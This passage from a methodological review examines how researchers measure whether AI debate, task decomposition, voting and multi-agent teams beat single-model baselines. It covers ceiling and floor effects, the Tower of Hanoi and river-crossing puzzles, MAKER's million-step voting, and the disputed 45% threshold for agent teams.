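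The results were similar for logic problems and the QuALITY stories. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, both lines were mostly flat. This could be a ceiling effect, since Kenton and colleagues point out that models probably know many of the facts without the article. It could also be noise, because each dataset contributed only 20 questions.

Researchers who compare two judges need at least one of them to be on the slope. Suppose, with invented values, that the slope runs from a general rating of 1,150 to 1,300 and that α is 1. Judges rated 1,100 and 1,150 will then perform equally well, and so will judges rated 1,300 and 1,350. Judges rated 1,200 and 1,250 will differ by 50 Elo points in judging, which raises the odds of a right verdict by a third, for example from 75% to 80%. Researchers would therefore see an effect of general ability only with this last pair,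 although the ratings in every pair are 50 points apart. A pilot with several judges whose ratings are widely spaced is safer than a large experiment with two similar judges.

The curve shows a judge's skill during a debate. Measuring how much the debate helped requires a second curve for the same judges answering alone. The benefit is the distance between the two curves, so it could be near zero for weak judges who can't follow a debate and for strong judges who don't need one. Kenton and colleagues' results on closed tasks look a little like this, since only a judge of middling skill clearly gained, but four judges are too few to establish how the benefit varies with skill.

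### Puzzles that grow one disk at a time

Researchers can also keep the same model and vary the task. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

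Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with similar models that don't. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each level of difficulty and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Like EleutherAI's nested sums, the comparison involves decomposition only in a loose sense.

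"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on puzzles of increasing size. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both scored zero on the hardest. A researcher who had tested only very small or very large puzzles would have concluded that extended reasoning doesn't help.

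A model that scores zero in 25 attempts may still have some ability, since the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 13%. But Shojaee and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in all four puzzles and concluded that the models had a fundamental limit. They also found that reasoning models wrote out less of their working as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models were well below the token limit.

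Compounding errors alone can produce much of this pattern. Suppose a single mistake spoils the solution, and one solver makes each move correctly 99% of the time and another 99.9%.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% | 99.7% | 3 points |
| 5 | 31 | 73.2% | 96.9% | 24 points |
| 7 | 127 | 27.9% | 88.1% | 60 points |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 35.9% | 36 points |
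| 13 | 8,191 | 0% | 0.03% | 0 points |

Neither solver gets worse at making a move as the tower grows. The gap between them starts small, becomes very large and then disappears only because the number of moves increases. A sudden fall to zero therefore isn't good evidence of a sudden loss of ability, though the growing number of moves doesn't explain why ordinary models sometimes won on the easiest puzzles or why the reasoning models wrote less near the collapse.

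### Impossible crossings and answers that didn't fit

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, argued that part of the floor effect came from the test. Automatic marking can miss that a puzzle is impossible, as it did with the river-crossing puzzle.

In that puzzle, *n* actors and their *n* agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more. But six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat.

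When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank has equal numbers of actors and agents. A boat for three can keep the numbers equal only by carrying one actor and one agent, unless it moves every agent off one of the banks. The first crossing that leaves agents on both banks can put at most three agents across. Bringing the boat back leaves at most two there, and further round trips move one pair over and one pair back. The trip that clears the first bank of agents can carry at most three, so there can be no more than five agents.

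At those levels, every model scores zero however well it reasons. No protocol could raise that score, so in the terms of the first section, the movable share is zero. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends checking that a puzzle is solvable before testing anyone on it. This is easy for puzzles like these, because a short program can search every position.

Its other main objection was that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. A model that also lists the moves in its working reaches the limit one disk sooner. Researchers could avoid this problem by accepting a short program that prints the moves.

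These objections don't explain every failure. Models also collapsed on the checkers puzzle, where ten pieces of each colour need only 120 moves, well within the limit. The falling amount of working is harder to interpret. The reply suggests that models can partly detect their own limits, so they may stop early when the list of moves is likely to be too long. That could explain the fall on the Tower of Hanoi, but it is a poor explanation for puzzles with short solutions.

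The reply also points out that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has long solutions, but a simple rule gives every move. River crossing puzzles can have much shorter solutions but still require a search. "Harder" therefore means something different in each puzzle, and a protocol that helps with long, easy sequences may not help with short, difficult ones.

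### A million moves without a mistake

Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported that a system called MAKER solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER split the task into single moves, gave each to a separate AI agent, and used voting to settle each one.

Without voting, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and practically no chance of getting through a million. To have an even chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, an agent could average only about one mistake in every 1.5 million moves.

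One of the voting rules samples answers for a move until some answer has *k* votes. With *k* = 3, a wrong answer wins only if it gets three votes before the right one does. If an agent is wrong with probability *e*, errors are independent and all wrong votes agree, the chance of this is about 10*e*³. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 per call therefore becomes about 1 in 100 million per move. The next table shows the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

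| Accuracy of one call | No voting | First to 3 votes | First to 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | practically 0% | 99.0% | almost 100% |
| 99% | practically 0% | 0.003% | 98.7% |

Voting takes few model calls relative to what it achieves. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds, so those rounds accounted for almost all the calls. Three votes per move still means more than 3 million calls.

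The calculation depends on errors being independent. If the model gets a particular position wrong more often than not, extra votes will only confirm the mistake. A few moves took noticeably more rounds than others, and discarding suspicious responses, called red-flagging, reduced the problem.

This experiment avoided both a ceiling and a floor. A single model writing out every move would score zero, since at ten tokens per move the list would be 10 million tokens long. The puzzle is solvable, and a program can check every move. The result is therefore strong evidence that splitting up a task and voting on the pieces can succeed where one long answer can't.

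The gain depends, however, on what the lone model is allowed to do. If it can run code, it can write a program of a few lines that prints all the moves in seconds. That baseline leaves no headroom, and MAKER produces the same list at a much higher cost.

The task also came with an ideal decomposition. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can alternate between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. An agent needs to know only the current position and whether to move the smallest disk or another one. It doesn't need to understand why earlier agents moved as they did, and the plan won't turn out to be wrong halfway through.

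Ought's relay programmers had no such rule. They had to decide what the steps were, explain them to strangers and notice when an approach was failing. Voting can't easily replace this work, because people splitting up an open question may all propose different subquestions, and there may be no program to check which are useful. The million-step result shows how to carry out a good decomposition reliably once someone has found it.

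## 2025 to 2026: Strong single-agent baselines and the disputed 45% threshold

A single model could not write out the million moves in MAKER's task, so a team had a lot of room to improve on it. On most practical tasks, one model can already do part of the job, and a team is only worth using if it does better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured when teams do better and when they do worse. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, and a later one covers 260. A configuration combines a model, a benchmark and a way of organizing agents. An agent is a model that works in repeated steps and can use tools such as web search.

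Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Centralized: an orchestrator divides the task, hands out the parts and combines the results.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator divides the task, and the agents also message each other.
- Decentralized: the agents discuss the whole task until they agree.
- Independent: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

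Only the centralized and hybrid teams clearly decomposed tasks. All five arrangements had the same prompts, tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Teams used some of those tokens for messages, which left them fewer for thinking than a single agent had.

The relative changes ranged from +80.8% (+28 percentage points) for centralized teams on financial research to −70.0% (−40 percentage points) for independent teams on a planning game. The next table shows average scores for the centralized teams, which divide the work, with benchmarks ordered by the single agent's score.

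| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Centralized team | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |
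| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. The averages fit this only loosely. Financial research and PlanCraft account for nearly all of the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table. Among the other four benchmarks, the largest loss came where the single agent scored only 34.4%. Decentralized teams, which discuss the task without dividing it, gained 3.5 points on WorkBench, where the single agent was strongest.

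Financial research is also easier to split up than PlanCraft. In financial research, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. A typical PlanCraft task is to build a wall, which a lone agent did in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralized team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues consider decomposability the critical difference between the two tasks. With so few benchmarks, it is hard to separate that difference from the effect of a strong baseline.

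### Where the 45% comes from

The threshold comes from a regression with 20 parameters, which predicts a configuration's score. Three of its terms matter here:

0.250*B* + 0.040*N* − 0.236*BN*

*B* is the single agent's score and *N* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Increasing *N* by one unit changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236*B*, which is zero when *B* is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17. Above that point, adding agents lowers the predicted score. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a single-agent score of about 45%.

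The benchmark averages imply a mean single-agent score of about 46%, so the exact crossing should be slightly higher than 45%. It is close to the mean because the agent-count term is close to zero (0.040), which means extra agents made little difference at an average baseline. Any downward slope therefore had to cross zero nearby. Harder or easier benchmarks might have moved the crossing. Even with these six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the agent-count term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would allow a crossing anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the mean to 0.7 above it.

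The regression's cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores it wasn't fitted to. A model with only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the 16 extra parameters, including all those involving the baseline, add very little predictive power. Kim and colleagues describe the full regression as the best of the four they compare, but it ranks last on the measure that Engels and colleagues used to choose between curves, which penalizes extra parameters.

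The coefficient behind the threshold, −0.236, has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 configurations are treated as independent. But they come from only six benchmarks, and the coefficient is no longer significant once the standard errors are adjusted for this. The term for the baseline itself remains significant, but its coefficient is positive, which shows that tasks on which one agent does well are also easier for teams. This would be true with or without a threshold, so the term does not confirm that the benefits of teams saturate, as Kim and colleagues say it does.

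They also checked the 45% rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. Each pair had only 20 tasks, so the typical 95% interval extended 20 percentage points either way. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated a check of this size. Even when the benefit of a team declined as the baseline rose, the rule got 15 of 16 right in only 4% of the simulations. The original result is probably partly due to luck, or to some feature of the data that the simulation left out.

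### A slope that noise can create

Plotting a team's gain against the single agent's score has a built-in bias. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so good luck that raises the single agent's score also shrinks the measured gain, and bad luck does the reverse. The points then slope downward even if teams help equally at every level of ability.

Yang and Shi work out the size of this bias. Let β be the true slope and λ the share of the variation in baselines that reflects real ability instead of sampling noise. The measured slope then tends towards

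λβ − (1 − λ)

Suppose real ability varies between models by 15 points (an invented figure) and each baseline comes from 20 tasks, which adds noise of about 11 points. Then λ is 15²/(15² + 11²), or 0.65. With a true slope of zero, the measured slope is −0.35, so a baseline 10 points higher seems to reduce the team's gain by 3.5 points.

Kim and colleagues' regression predicts scores instead of gains, but it is probably open to the same problem because the 260 configurations include the single agents. A single agent's score is also its baseline, so the two contain the same noise, while a team's score shares none of that noise. Measuring a model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain would fix this.

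### Too little room, or a real cost?

If the decline is real, it could come from the test, because a bounded score leaves a team less room to improve on a strong single agent. It could also come from the team itself, because coordination may hurt performance more than it helps when one agent is already good.

A ceiling alone can't explain the threshold. It can at most shrink a gain to zero, yet centralized teams on PlanCraft scored half as much as the single agent. A baseline of 45% is also too far from the top of the scale for a ceiling to make gains look much smaller.

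The practical ceiling may be well below 100%, however. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real software problems, and tests check their solutions. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. No protocol can pass such a test by solving the problem properly, but a model that remembers the original fix might pass, so exposure in training can also raise the single-agent baseline. Both problems leave less room for a team to improve on that baseline. Centralized teams lost an average of 1.6 points on this benchmark, about a third of one task per model, which is far too little to show that dividing the work did harm.

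The second explanation has simple arithmetic behind it, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out for agents that discuss a question without dividing it. Suppose a share *p* of the agents is right. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. The share of right agents after the round is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

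Subtracting *p* gives the change, *a* − (*a* + *b*)*p*. Discussion makes no difference when this is zero, which happens at

*p*\* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Of 100 agents that start at 60% accuracy, discussion corrects 12 and spoils 6, so accuracy rises to 66%. If they start at 90% instead, it corrects 3 and spoils 9, so accuracy falls to 84%. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 75%. Both groups are equally good at discussing, but the second starts with more right answers that discussion can spoil.

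This is the break-even point from the three groups of questions in the first section, and it assumes that every question is within reach. If a share *h* of the questions is out of reach, the threshold falls to (1 − *h*)*a*/(*a* + *b*). Faulty tests on a tenth of the questions would lower it from 75% to 67.5%. A good way of checking answers raises the threshold. If a program caught nine out of ten harmful changes, *b* would fall to 0.01 and the threshold would rise to 97%. Even a very strong agent could then benefit from discussion, though a fair comparison would let the lone agent use the program too.

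A threshold of 45% requires *a* to be about 0.82 times *b*, which means discussion is slightly more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. That's plausible, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the ratio to reproduce the 45% and doesn't offer it as evidence. Nobody had measured *a* and *b* for Kim and colleagues' teams. The formula also assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many of the other agents are right, which is unlikely if agents tend to follow a majority.

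Measuring *a* and *b* requires a control group, because answers change even without discussion. An agent that ignored every message and answered afresh each time, with a 60% chance of being right, would correct 60% of its wrong answers and spoil 40% of its right ones. That would give *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4 and an apparent threshold of 60%, although the messages had no influence.

*PACE* treats the 45% figure as a description of the benchmarks Kim and colleagues tested. Baseline scores depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers chose, so a difference between high and low baselines may be a difference between kinds of task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for a break in results from several published studies and found none. In one of those studies, by Tran and Kiela, single agents were ahead at every budget from 500 thinking tokens upward, whatever their baseline accuracy.

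### Customer service below the threshold

Yang and Shi tested the rule in October 2026 on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A language model played the customer. The single agent handled the whole conversation. The team was centralized and divided the work among three agents. An orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy.

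Each of six models attempted 50 tasks per company, three times each, both alone and as a team. The team's output, including hidden reasoning, was capped at four times what the single agent wrote in one of its longer conversations. Thirteen model-company pairings passed the study's mechanical checks. The single agent beat the team in 12 and tied in one, and the team scored 30 points lower on average.

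Only two of the 13 baselines were clearly below 45%. These two matter most for the rule, because above 45% its prediction is the same as the simpler prediction that the single agent always wins.

| Model and company | One agent | Team | Change in points | Change with no spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, telephone | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telephone | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22.0 | +0.7 |
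| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | +2.7 | +1.3 |

The rule predicts a gain in the two clear cases, but the team scored lower than the single agent in both. In the third row, the baseline was too close to 45% to test the rule. When Yang and Shi repeated that pairing with a different model as the customer, the single agent scored 37.3% and the team scored 10 points higher, as the rule predicts. This was the only clear gain among the study's many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

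Both clear cases also come from the telephone company. The same two models averaged 55% and 78% on the other two companies, so their low scores on the telephone company came more from hard tasks than from weak models. To avoid the built-in bias, Yang and Shi compared the team's gain with each model's score on the other companies. The slope was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so the benefit of a team might fall steeply as ability rises or not fall at all.

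The team had a serious flaw, which was that its orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the second agent's tools. Only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change a record went through exactly as written, far below the 90% minimum that Yang and Shi had set before the study. Some orders named tools that didn't exist. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the share to 72%, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the study with this change.

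Running out of budget did even more damage, as conversations that hit the spending limit account for 74% of the team's average loss. With Gemini 3 Flash at the telephone company, the single agent scored 91.3% and the team 10.7%, and the team hit the limit in 68% of its conversations. A score that low is close to a floor, so it is weak evidence about whether dividing the work could help with a looser limit or a less wasteful orchestrator. Even without a limit, though, the team only matched the single agent in one of the two clear cases, while writing 5.5 times as much, and it still lost in the other.

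Across the 13 pairings, the team did worse than the single agent on 330 of the 650 combinations of a task and a model, and better on 43. It also didn't measurably reduce the errors it was supposed to catch, such as wrongful changes to a customer's record.

These results are good evidence against using this team, and they show that a baseline below 45% doesn't guarantee a gain. They can't show where a threshold would lie for a better team.

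### A vote as the baseline

Many studies compare a team of agents with a single greedy answer, which a model produces by picking the most likely next word at every step. Five agents that talk for two rounds call the model ten times. If they beat one greedy answer, the gain might come from their discussion or from having more attempts.

*PACE* illustrates the difference with results from Choi, Zhu and Li, averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs. In all of these systems, every agent answers the whole question.

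| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 67.0% |
| Vote among five separate answers | 74.7% |
| Five agents after discussion | 71.5% |

Voting on the five answers that the agents give before they read each other's messages adds almost 8 points over one run. The discussion that follows lowers the score by about 3 points, leaving it 4.5 points above one run. A researcher who measured only the first and last rows would credit the discussion with a gain that came from the extra answers.

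Much of the average loss from discussion comes from one pairing, in which a small model's arithmetic score fell from 99% to 76%. Without that pairing, the average loss would be 1.6 points. Discussion beat the vote in six of the 14 pairings, tied in one and lost in seven, and the median difference was less than a point. The safer conclusion is that discussion added nothing to the vote on these tasks.

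Whether a baseline is fair depends on what the researchers want to show. If they claim that communication helped, the team should beat a baseline that used at least as much computation. To show that it didn't help, they can compare the team with a baseline that used no more computation. The vote in the example needs only the first half of the discussion's calls, so a larger budget can't explain its wins.

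Counting calls isn't enough to equalize the budgets, since agents also have to read each other's messages. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the total cost equals that of

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of a call's tokens that the answer itself takes up. For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.2, *k* is 14. A team like this should therefore face a vote among 14 answers before anyone credits it with a gain.

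Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies. Five reported two baselines, a single greedy answer and a vote or other combination of several answers, which allowed 318 comparisons. The team of agents beat the single greedy answer in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it no longer led when compared with the combined answers. Most of the 318 comparisons come from studies of debate and similar methods. The rest mainly concern automatically designed workflows, some of which can divide a task, so the total doesn't measure how decomposition alone performs.

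By the paper's own estimate, only 15 of the 53 apparent wins were large enough to stand out from chance, assuming a moderate correlation between the two systems' answers. Six of the nine studies set out to check the claims made for multi-agent systems, and one supplied more than a third of all the configurations. Another reported its single-agent baselines' best score across several runs, which biases the comparison against the teams. The review is convincing about the danger of a greedy baseline, but its figures don't show how often teams fail in general.

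Voting also doesn't suit every task. Two correct repairs to a program may not share a line of code, so there may be no matching answers to count. For work like this, *PACE* recommends generating several separate attempts, then using one more call to choose one or combine them. That baseline involves a little communication but no division of the task.

Equal computation is a stricter test than amplification needs, because a team that beats one greedy answer is already useful for amplification. Comparing the team with a vote tests whether the copies needed to split up the work. If ten separate answers and a vote do as well as the team, the experiment has shown that repetition helps but hasn't tested decomposition.

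### What can a message add?

When every agent has the same evidence, discussion can't give any of them new information about the answer. Each message depends only on the shared question, earlier messages and random choices made by the models, and those earlier messages came from the same sources. In the notation of information theory, let *Y* be the right answer, *X* the shared evidence and *H* the full record of the discussion. Then

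*I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*) = 0

which means that someone who had *X* and could reason perfectly would learn nothing more about *Y* by reading *H*.

Real models make reasoning mistakes, so a discussion can help even without new evidence, because one model may point out a step that another missed. But that help comes from extra thinking, and a single model could use the same tokens to think longer or try again. The proof doesn't establish which use of the tokens is better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 250 exam questions. Five copies that discussed each question scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of discussion.

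The argument doesn't apply when agents bring in different evidence, as the debaters in the hidden-story experiments did. In financial research, agents that search different sources collect facts the others don't have, which may be part of why dividing that task worked so well. PlanCraft's agents, by contrast, could all see the same inventory.

Agents with different evidence can still fail. In another test with the same small model, five agents chose among four candidates. All of them saw clues that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw some of the clues that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the clues scored 92.5%, so the questions were not too hard for the model. A vote among five agents with partial clues scored 7.7%, and discussion raised this to 18.2%.

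Both scores are below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the 10-point gain with communication doesn't show that the agents combined their clues. They shared all of their private clues on only 6% of the questions. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced their messages with messages about unrelated questions, accuracy rose to 24.8%. An agent surrounded by others who favoured the wrong candidate almost never changed its answer, but it often did when it received irrelevant messages.
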